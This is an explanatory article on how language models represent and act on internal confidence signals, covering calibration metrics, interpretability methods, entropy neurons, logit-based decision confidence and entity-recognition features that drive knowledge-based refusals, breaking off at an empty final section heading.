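# How language models form and act on internal confidence signals

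## What a confidence signal is and how it is studied inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, computing at each step a probability for every piece that could come next. Some of its answers to factual questions are right, and others are false but just as fluent. A confidence signal is any quantity, inside the network or in its output, that tends to be higher when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Psychologists study confidence in people and animals, whose sense of being right or wrong can lead them to change their minds, gather more evidence or skip a test. Research on confidence in language models uses vocabulary from psychology and draws on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

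In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish uncertainty from confidence, two terms that many papers use interchangeably. They define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions, which has no correct value, and confidence as the model's belief that a particular answer is correct, which anyone with the right answer can check. The two do not always correspond. A model may give the same wrong answer to a maths problem every time, with hardly any spread, or phrase one opinion in twenty different ways.

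### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for the token at each position in the sequence, and that vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately and seems to supply much of the model's factual knowledge.

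Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its own output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state h after layer l, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention output + MLP output

The vector at any depth equals the token's original vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Experimenters can therefore add a vector of their own, and the later layers will process it like any other contribution.

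Attention in these models is causal, meaning that a head at one position can draw on that position and earlier ones but not on later ones (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). This restriction is very useful for studying confidence. For example, a prompt might contain a question, "Answer:", the model's answer, a line break, and then a request to rate confidence that ends in "Confidence:". Three positions matter here. The pre-answer position is the last prompt token before the model answers, which is the colon after "Answer". The post-answer position is the first token after the answer, which is the line break. The rating position is the last token before the model states its confidence, which is the colon after "Confidence".

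The request for a rating comes after the line break that follows the answer, so it cannot influence anything the model computes there. The experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) rely on this. If the model represents its confidence at that line break, it must do so without being prompted to.

### From logits to two kinds of confidence

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the current position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

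Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then either takes the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs again.

Dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax changes how peaked the resulting distribution is. With a temperature of 2, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The first token is still the most likely, but by a smaller margin. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution instead.

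Log-probability confidence is the probability that the output distribution gives to the chosen answer, which is 0.67 in the example before any rescaling. The name comes from the logarithm of this probability, which software commonly reports. Researchers favor multiple-choice questions because the whole answer can be a single digit. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, and it depends on wording as well as content. For example, "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, but the model splits probability between them.

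Stated confidence is the rating a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, collected it in a separate run. They showed each model the question, the options and the answer it had already picked, and asked for one of ten phrases running from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. Many commercial systems do not expose their token probabilities, so a stated rating may be the most direct signal their users can get. The model produces the words "Almost certain" through logits and softmax, as it does any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the rating matches the log-probability of the answer.

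### Calibration and ranking

A confidence signal can be good because its values match how often the model is right, or because it separates right answers from wrong ones. Much confusion in this literature comes from treating these two properties as one.

Calibration concerns the numbers. In the standard illustration, from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a hundred predictions each made with confidence 0.8 should include eighty correct ones. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

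ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day, mostly image classifiers, were often badly overconfident, and that adjusting a single number, the temperature, could correct most of the error. They picked the temperature that worked best on a held-out set of examples and divided all later logits by it. This procedure, called temperature scaling, cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for one 110-layer image network. It doesn't change the network's answers, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change which is largest.

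The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A random signal scores 0.5 on average, and a signal that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right, assigning confidence 0.95 to each right answer and 0.85 to each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1 because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and a cut-off at 0.9 would catch every mistake. But the model is poorly calibrated. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 in the upper bin and 0.85 in the lower bin, which gives an ECE of 0.45. A second model that also gets half its answers right but assigns 0.5 to all of them is perfectly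 calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help find the errors.

Temperature scaling is guaranteed to leave the AUROC unchanged only when there are two options, although Kumaran, Daw and colleagues describe the AUROC as unaffected by it. For example, one question might have logits 10, 9 and 0, and another 1.8, 0 and 0. Their top answers have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.75 at temperature 1, but 0.62 and 0.55 at temperature 2, which reverses the order of the two questions. Across a whole dataset, the effect on the AUROC may well be small.

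### Reading and changing the inside of a model

ECE and AUROC measure how a confidence signal relates to correctness. Researchers use four main techniques to find where the signal is located in the model and whether anything downstream depends on it.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's activations, the vectors the model computes as it runs. They run the model on many questions, save the residual stream at some layer and position, and fit a set of weights so that the weighted sum of the vector's entries predicts a label, such as whether the answer was right. The language model itself stays fixed. Repeating this at each layer and position shows where the information can be read. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, warn that a probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the information, since the researcher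 trained the probe to extract it.

The success of simple probes suggests that many properties correspond to directions in the space of activations. If so, researchers can shift a model's activations along a direction and observe how its behaviour changes, which is called steering. A common method is to average the activations over high-confidence cases, subtract the average over low-confidence cases, and add a multiple of the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used 25 cases of each kind to study abstention, in which a model declines to answer. They kept only cases where the model had answered correctly, so that the two groups would differ in confidence and not in correctness. If adding the vector raises a model's confidence ratings and subtracting it lowers them, the direction has some causal influence on the ratings, though the model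 may also represent confidence elsewhere.

Patching copies activations from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart and checks how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". For confidence, the informative version starts from a damaged run. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues hid the answer by replacing its tokens' vectors with averages, then put back the original activation at a single position. If the original confidence rating returns, that one activation was enough to restore it.

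In ablation, the researcher instead starts with an intact run and replaces one activation with its average over many prompts, which removes whatever was specific to this prompt. If the behaviour fails, it depended on that activation. An older variant overwrites the activation with zeros, but zero has no special meaning in the network, so the average is a less arbitrary replacement.

Restoring a component tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablating it tests whether it is needed. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different answers. If either of two components can do a job alone, restoring one in a damaged run brings the behaviour back, but ablating one in an intact run changes nothing because the other still does the job. If the job takes both, ablating either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. Real networks do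 contain backups. In one study they describe, other components compensated for about 70% of the loss when researchers ablated one. A null result from either technique is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

### First-order and second-order confidence

If these methods find a signal that influences behaviour, the next step is to work out what kind of signal it is. For this, most of the recent papers use a distinction that Fleming and Daw (2017) drew in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, where they were modelling people.

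In their set-up, a person judges whether something on a screen is moving left or right. The true direction is −1 (left) or +1 (right), and the person receives a noisy internal sample x, centred on the true value. The person answers "right" if x is above zero and "left" otherwise. In a first-order system, confidence comes from the same x. If both directions are equally likely and the noise has variance 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability of rightward motion as 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). A sample of 0.3 leads to the answer "right" with confidence 0.65, and a sample of 0.05 leads to the same answer with confidence 0.52.

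First-order confidence in a two-way choice cannot fall below 0.5. No sample can yield "right" with confidence 0.4, because any x that made left more probable would be below zero, and the person would have answered "left". The person can be unsure but can never conclude that the answer just given was wrong.

Fleming and Daw consider two ways around the floor on confidence. In the simpler one, more evidence arrives after the choice. If the person who answered "right" on a sample of 0.3 then receives a second, equally noisy sample of −1, the combined evidence puts confidence in "right" at 0.20, and the person has detected a probable error. In the fuller, second-order model, the choice and the confidence rest on separate but correlated samples, as if one person were judging another's decision. The judge also treats the decision itself as evidence. In one of their simulations, the judge's own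 sample is neutral, but confidence is about 0.7 because the judge takes into account that the decider is usually right. If the two samples are identical, the model reduces to the first-order case and the floor returns.

Some human evidence supports the second-order model. In both experiments in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, people's confidence ratings separated their right answers from their wrong ones more efficiently when information about their own response was available to them. The model also predicts lower overall confidence after a response, but only one of the experiments showed this. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, all three models produce confidence that rises with the strength of the evidence on correct trials and falls with it on errors, so this pattern cannot show which model is right, even though it looks like self-monitoring.

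Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues apply the distinction to language models. On a first-order account, stated confidence is a readout of the token log-probabilities that produced the answer. On a second-order account, it reflects a partly separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The architecture allows this second evaluation because the answer becomes part of the text and later positions can attend to it.

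Two details change in the transfer. With four options, the top answer may have a probability of only 0.3, so a first-order system can register that its answer is more likely wrong than right, but it cannot rate another option higher. The argument also assumes that the system gives its top answer. A model that samples at random will sometimes output a lower-ranked token, and the log-probabilities alone then show that another answer was better.

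### Existence, use and metacognition

Three claims about confidence signals are easy to confuse. The first is that a signal exists, which a probe or a good AUROC can establish. The second is that the model uses the signal, so that changing it changes what the model does. Showing this takes steering, patching or ablation, or at least a behavioural test that rules out other explanations. The third is that using the signal amounts to metacognition, which is hard to establish partly because it depends on how metacognition is defined.

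Psychologists generally divide metacognition into monitoring, which means assessing one's own performance, and control, which means acting on that assessment by answering or abstaining, checking again, or changing strategy. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed how researchers apply the word to language models in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed meaning. Some definitions require only that a model can evaluate its competence from its internal representations, while another requires observable changes of strategy when the task changes. Under the psychologists' division, a model needs both monitoring and control, and either can fail without the other. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues had to exclude a Llama model with 70 billion parameters from their analysis because it abstained on just 4% of questions. That rate is equally compatible with a model that has no useful confidence signal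 and one that has a good signal but answers even when its confidence is very low.

Even a model that meets both criteria might be doing something simple. A rule that withholds the answer whenever the top probability is below some threshold monitors a quantity and acts on it, yet it is first-order throughout. It is debatable whether such a rule counts as metacognition, and experiments are needed to determine whether language models do anything more.

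## Confidence in the output probabilities

A language model assigns a log-probability to every answer it gives, which provides a measure of confidence even when no one asks how sure it is. Some research looks for the model components that make the output distribution sharper or flatter. Other research tests whether the final logits behave as an estimate of correctness should.

### Entropy neurons

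Researchers usually measure how flat a distribution is by its entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

The three-token example from the previous section, with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, has an entropy of 0.83 (using natural logarithms). Raising the temperature to 2 increases the entropy to 1.02, close to the 1.10 for three equally likely tokens. Higher entropy corresponds to lower confidence in the top token.

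*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how a small set of neurons controls entropy in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and reports similar neurons in several larger models. Each neuron is a unit of an MLP. It computes a single number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector of output weights to the residual stream. The entropy neurons are in the last layer, and their output weights are unusually large but barely favour any token over another. This is puzzling at first because training includes weight decay, which constantly shrinks weights, so large ones tend to survive only if they reduce the model's errors.

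The unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits. In GPT-2 Small, it maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits, so every direction in the residual stream could affect the output. Stolfo and colleagues measured how strongly the matrix amplifies each direction and found a sharp drop to almost zero around the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the last dozen or so directions, which barely affect the logits.

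Before the unembedding, though, the vector passes through layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This brings every vector to about the same length. Writing into the near-empty directions makes the vector longer, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number and the rest of the vector shrinks.

Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3 and the rest is zero. An entropy neuron then adds a component of length 4 in a direction that doesn't affect the logits. The two parts are perpendicular, so the total length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5. LayerNorm's divisor grows by a factor of 5/3, so the part that affects the logits reaches the unembedding at 3/5 of its former size. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the probabilities go from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. This has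 the same effect as a temperature of 5/3, and the most likely token doesn't change.

To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron twice, once letting LayerNorm respond and once freezing its divisor at the original value, so that the neuron could affect the logits only directly. They compared the resulting changes in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a large part of the effect, in some cases most of it. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

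One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, 11.2378 (number 2378 in layer 11, the last layer when counting from zero), keeps the model from becoming as confident as it otherwise would. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 tokens of web text and repeated them, so that the model could predict the second copy by continuing the first. Entropy drops sharply in the second copy. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its average level in the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to a further 70%. In ordinary text containing a repeated six-token phrase, the same intervention lowered entropy by up to 20%. The neuron's activity slightly increases loss on correct predictions but greatly reduces it on confident errors. In one passage, the model wrongly assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting spike in loss. Holding two other entropy neurons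 at their averages raised entropy slightly, so not all entropy neurons make the model less confident.

In repeated text, the neuron's activation depends partly on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Stolfo and colleagues forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token of the sequence, where attention heads often attend when inactive. The neuron's activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated passages, which removes any information about the particular token to copy, the activation fell only to about 8. So the neuron seems to respond mostly to a generic signal that the text is repeating. This signal is a cue that confidence may be too high, but it doesn't indicate whether the next prediction is right.

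### Token-frequency neurons

When the context gives little information about the next token, a sensible guess is to predict each token according to how common it is overall. In Pythia 410M, an open research model whose training text is public, Stolfo and colleagues found that the output distribution moved closer to the overall token frequencies as entropy rose. To find neurons responsible for this shift, they used a version of the freezing experiment. They ablated each last-layer neuron, then repeated the ablation while holding fixed the component of the logits that follows log frequency. Some neurons had much less effect in the second run. These token-frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, so they can change which token is most likely.

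One of them, neuron 23.417, lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, which moves the output towards the token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to the model otherwise predicting common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. On repeated text, holding this neuron at its average raised entropy, so its activity there was making the model more confident. A neuron's effect on confidence can therefore change direction depending on what the model is reading.

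*Distributed Specialization* (2025) used ablation in Pythia and GPT-2 models to find the last-layer neurons that matter most for rare tokens. These neurons act in coordination but are scattered through the network, with no dedicated module, according to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) attributes part of the preference for common tokens to a few "outlier" dimensions of the last layer's activations. Setting these dimensions to zero made most models predict frequent tokens less and rare tokens more.

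### Later tests of the entropy-neuron account

If entropy neurons work by changing LayerNorm's divisor, they should do nothing in a model whose divisor never changes. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models by replacing the divisor with a constant at one place after another in GPT-2, fine-tuning as they went. In the resulting version of GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The model had also become overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its ECE rose to 0.034 from about 0.019 (printed as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020). Baroni and colleagues doubt that the disabled neurons explain the whole increase, because without LayerNorm every other component also receives more variable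 inputs.

The claim that entropy neurons don't change the prediction needs further qualification. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that contradict what they learned in training, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 normally completed this with "English", but with its entropy neurons ablated it wrote "Japanese". Such reversals were rare. Ablation changed 0.4% of Phi-1.5's remembered answers into copies of the prompt's answer, compared with 0.2% for random sets of neurons. The effect was clearer where the model had originally given neither answer, with 2.5% of these cases becoming copies, compared with 0.3% in the control. The largest shift towards copying they highlight is 6.2%, in Llama-3-8B, where the entropy neurons also lacked the large output weights that made such neurons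 stand out in GPT-2.

Because of this link with copying, an answer that a model has correctly taken from a retrieved document can look more uncertain than it should. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, found that induction heads affect entropy in two opposing ways when a model answers from a supplied text. The heads support the correct answer, and ablating them made it less probable and raised entropy overall. But the heads also activate entropy neurons, which partly offset this effect by raising entropy. Ablating the heads reduced these neurons' activity, and ablating the neurons lowered entropy. To compensate, the researchers gave entropy less weight whenever the induction heads were active. On one question-answering dataset, with Llama 2 7B, this raised the AUROC for detecting unsupported answers from 0.65 to 0.72.

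Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, often makes models overconfident, and entropy neurons were an obvious possible cause. Du, Li and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama and Mistral models in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). The two versions had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar output weights, so they concluded that these neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. The comparison rules out a new or rebuilt set of neurons, but it covered weights rather than activations, so post-training could still have changed how strongly earlier layers activate the same neurons.

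Entropy neurons are the final stage of a longer process, so something earlier in the network must set their activation. The main gap in this line of work is that these experiments show what that is only for repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues also acknowledge that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence, and their experiments concern next-token prediction rather than question answering.

### Statistical decision confidence

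Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, asked what a model's answer logits represent, rather than how the network produces them. They wanted to know whether the logits measure the evidence a rational observer would use to calculate the chance of being right, or mix real evidence with irrelevant cues. A score that mixes the two can still predict correctness and even be well calibrated.

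They used questions with two possible answers and took the difference between the two logits, LD. The sign of LD shows which answer the model chose, and its size, |LD|, determines the log-probability confidence, because with only two options softmax gives the chosen answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−|LD|)). An |LD| of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73, and an |LD| of 3 to 0.95.

Their benchmark comes from neuroscience, where researchers have used it to study confidence in animals and people. Statistical decision confidence is the probability that a choice is correct, given the noisy internal evidence on which the choice was based. The set-up is close to Fleming and Daw's first-order model, except that the evidence varies in strength. The experimenter chooses a value Δ, which is positive when one answer is right and negative when the other is, and the observer's internal sample is

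d = Δ + ε

where ε is noise. As before, the sign of the sample determines the choice, and its size determines the confidence. If LD rises and falls with d, it should show four signatures.

Two of these signatures are easy to satisfy. As Δ increasingly favours an answer, the model should choose that answer more often, and LD should move steadily in the same direction. A crude score that only ranks stronger evidence above weaker evidence would pass both tests. The third signature is harder to satisfy. Among trials with the same Δ, and so the same objective difficulty, the model should be correct more often when |LD| is larger.

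The fourth is the folded X. As evidence gets stronger, |LD| should rise on correct trials and fall on errors. The fall on errors is surprising, since one might expect easier questions to make a model more confident whether or not it is right. But an error on an easy trial requires the noise to overcome strong evidence for the right answer. Noise that large is rare, and noise large enough to push LD far past zero is rarer still, so most errors on easy trials end up just on the wrong side of zero. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the averages are as follows.

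| Strength of evidence | Accuracy | Average size of d when correct | Average size of d when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Plotting signed LD against signed evidence, with separate lines for correct and wrong answers, produces an X shape. Taking absolute values folds the X into two branches that start together and spread apart.

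This is difficult to apply to a language model because the same image and question always produce the same logits, so there is no noise from one trial to the next. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues therefore generated many images with the same Δ that differed in irrelevant details, such as the exact position of a shape. These differences shift the model's internal evidence and so take the place of noise.

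### Where the folded X appeared

Three tasks were visual. In the contrast task, the model chose the higher-contrast of two patches of visual noise. In the size task, it chose the larger of two circles, and in the shape task it judged whether a rounded rectangle was more angular or more round. In the fourth task, it chose the more populous of two cities from memory. The models were Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini Flash 3. The first three answered directly. Gemini Flash 3 reasons in writing before it answers, and its logits saturate once it has stated an answer, so the researchers cut off its reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for the answer then. They also used harder questions about blurred pictures of objects from the CLEVR benchmark.

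| Task | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemini Flash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Folded X | Flat on errors | Folded X | Folded X |
| Size | Folded X | Folded X | Excluded | Not reported |
| Shape | Folded X | Folded X | Folded X | Not reported |
| City population | Folded X | Folded X | Not reported | Not reported |
| Blurred scenes | Flat or rising on errors | Not reported | Not reported | Flat on errors |

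In the first four tasks, |LD| predicted correctness among trials of similar difficulty in every combination of model and task analysed. For Qwen on the contrast task, evidence strength alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.907 for |LD| alone and 0.926 for the two together. On this task, for each unit of evidence, Qwen's |LD| rose by 8.08 on correct trials and fell by 1.11 on errors. Gemma 4's results on the size task are missing because the model was right only 51% of the time, mainly due to a strong bias towards one of the two responses.

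These results are good evidence that the logits follow a graded internal measure of the evidence, though some are weaker than the table suggests. Gemma 3's flat error line on the contrast task is a partial miss in a task where the experimenters fully controlled the evidence, although Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues treat it as neutral. The shape task has no objective line between angular and round, so they set the boundary for each model where its own answers split evenly, which was 73% of the way from a square to a circle for Qwen and 38% for Gemma 3. A "correct" answer is therefore one that agrees with the model's own typical judgement.

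The city task shows that a signal can pass these tests without being very useful. Qwen was right on 61.8% of 50,000 comparisons, and the true population ratio only weakly predicted its individual choices. The folded X still appeared, and it was sharper in Gemma 3, but |LD| separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59 in both models. This is possible because the signatures describe how confidence varies with evidence, and a noisy signal can still follow that pattern.

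The folded X did not appear with the blurred scenes, where Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 judged whether two groups of objects were equal in number or whether a certain object was present. |LD| still rose on correct trials as the picture became clearer, but on errors it stayed roughly flat or, for Qwen's counting, rose slightly. Using |LD| together with the amount of blur still predicted correctness better than using blur alone, by 0.029 to 0.072 in AUROC.

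Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues argue that this does not count against statistical decision confidence. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the experimenter has no Δ to set, and nobody knows how blur affects the model's internal evidence. The folded X follows only if the experimenter has correctly identified the evidence the model uses. They imagine a memory test in which a model must say which of two items it has seen more often during the experiment. If the model cannot distinguish this familiarity from familiarity gained in training, its confidence may be rational given its own evidence and still not produce the folded X. This is a fair defence, but it limits what the framework can do. In complex tasks, which include most questions people ask language models, a missing folded X could mean that the model uses irrelevant information, neglects relevant information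 or combines evidence badly, and the test cannot distinguish between these causes.

Even with a clean folded X, |LD| could measure either a true probability of being correct or the raw strength of the evidence, since both would rank trials in the same order. To tell these apart, experimenters would have to vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength. If |LD| represents a probability, a given value should correspond to the same accuracy whether or not the evidence is reliable. If it represents raw evidence, accuracy at that value should drop as reliability falls. The experiments varied only one quantity, so their results cannot distinguish between the two. Fleming and Daw's simulations also showed that the folded X cannot establish that confidence is first-order.

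### From logits to a decision

A reliable confidence signal in the logits might not affect what the model does after it answers. To test this, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues showed Qwen the image, the question and its earlier answer from the contrast task again, and asked it to choose between outputting that answer and abstaining. They told it to abstain if it did not think the answer had a 60% chance of being correct.

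Qwen abstained on 87.7% of trials. The answers it gave were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all its original answers. |LD| predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.840, against 0.796 for the objective strength of the evidence, and combining the two raised the AUROC only to 0.843. A simple rule that abstains when |LD| is low matched Qwen's decisions on 91.6% of trials. Two unrelated policies that each abstained 87.7% of the time would agree on about 78% of trials by chance.

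Qwen was much better at ranking its answers than at applying the threshold. The answers it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, so a model that followed the 60% instruction accurately would have withheld very few of them. The researchers chose this wording because more permissive prompts made Qwen almost always answer and stricter ones made it almost always abstain.

The experiment also did not intervene on |LD|. When a model outputs an answer, only the token enters the text, not its probability. At the second decision, Qwen could have used what it had computed at the pre-answer position, which later positions can attend to, or it could have assessed the image and the answer afresh. Abstention would track |LD| either way. To tell which happened, researchers would have to change the confidence signal inside the model while keeping the image, question and answer the same.

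## Recognising a name and declining to answer

Log-probability confidence depends on the answer a model is about to give. For many questions, whether the model recognises the person, film or city mentioned is an earlier clue to whether it will answer correctly. Several researchers have found that language models represent this recognition internally. Changing the representation can make a model decline questions it would have answered, or answer questions it would have declined. These are refusals for lack of knowledge, not refusals of harmful requests.

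### Features for known and unknown names

Much of this work relies on sparse autoencoders. Each number in an activation vector usually helps to represent many unrelated things, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

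Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each a is how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many directions at once, so nearly all the a's are zero for any given vector. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses an autoencoder that describes each 2,048-number vector from Qwen3-1.7B with just 50 of 32,768 directions. Researchers call these directions features, and work out what each one represents by looking at the text that activates it. They can also use features to steer a model.

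In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that distinguish known from unknown names in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the models for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels therefore depend on what the model can recall, not on how famous the entity is, although a lucky guess could put an entity in the wrong group.

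For each feature, they read the activations at the last token of each name, then took the share of known names that activated the feature and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. They kept the features that worked best across all four kinds of entity. The best features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the top known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the top unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

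To test whether these features affect refusal, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the same model 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already refused to answer. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for every kind of entity, and it could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature lowered refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent a fact about a non-existent player. Refusals fell much further when the researchers edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. These results show that the direction can cause refusals and that the model's ordinary refusals depend on it. However, the steering was strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector, and the effects were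 weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Chat training seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to a new behaviour.

The features also affect whether the model can retrieve the fact. Certain attention heads in later layers move information about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the entity, and the known-entity feature made them attend more. Some of the refusals that steering produces may therefore occur because steering has stopped the model from recalling the fact. The features had a smaller effect on what the model said about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity,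 the model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. The known-entity feature shifted it further towards "Yes", and the unknown-entity feature shifted it towards "No".

### The default-refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how recognition leads to an answer or a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLPs, then drew attribution graphs, which map how these features raise or lower one another and the output on a single prompt. They tested the hypotheses from these graphs by changing features in the original model.

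The graphs suggest that Haiku refuses by default. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant excite a group of "can't answer" features, which promote replies that begin with an apology. The model has to suppress these "can't answer" features to give an informative answer.

The question "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" contains a name that Haiku doesn't recognise. Words related to sport activate features that promote naming a sport. The tokens of the name, together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which further excite the "can't answer" features already excited by the conversation format. Nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, so they outweigh the features that promote naming a sport, and Haiku's output is an apology that it can find no record of such a person.

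When the same question names Michael Jordan instead, the name activates features specific to Jordan. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. The pathway that promotes naming a sport then has the stronger effect on the output, and Haiku answers "Basketball". The conversation format also affects whether Haiku declines. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball".

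Interventions supported most of this account. Boosting the "known answer" and "known entity" features in the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they found only part of the mechanism.

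These results also cover only individual prompts, with no refusal rates over a large set of questions. Researchers from several organisations have since rebuilt the method for smaller open models and reproduced many of the original paper's findings. In their joint review, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, they caution that an attribution graph shows how a model handled one prompt and does not directly reveal a general algorithm. The Batkin and Jordan graphs are good evidence that Haiku contains such a circuit, but weaker evidence about how often the circuit determines whether Haiku answers.

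### Recognition without refusal

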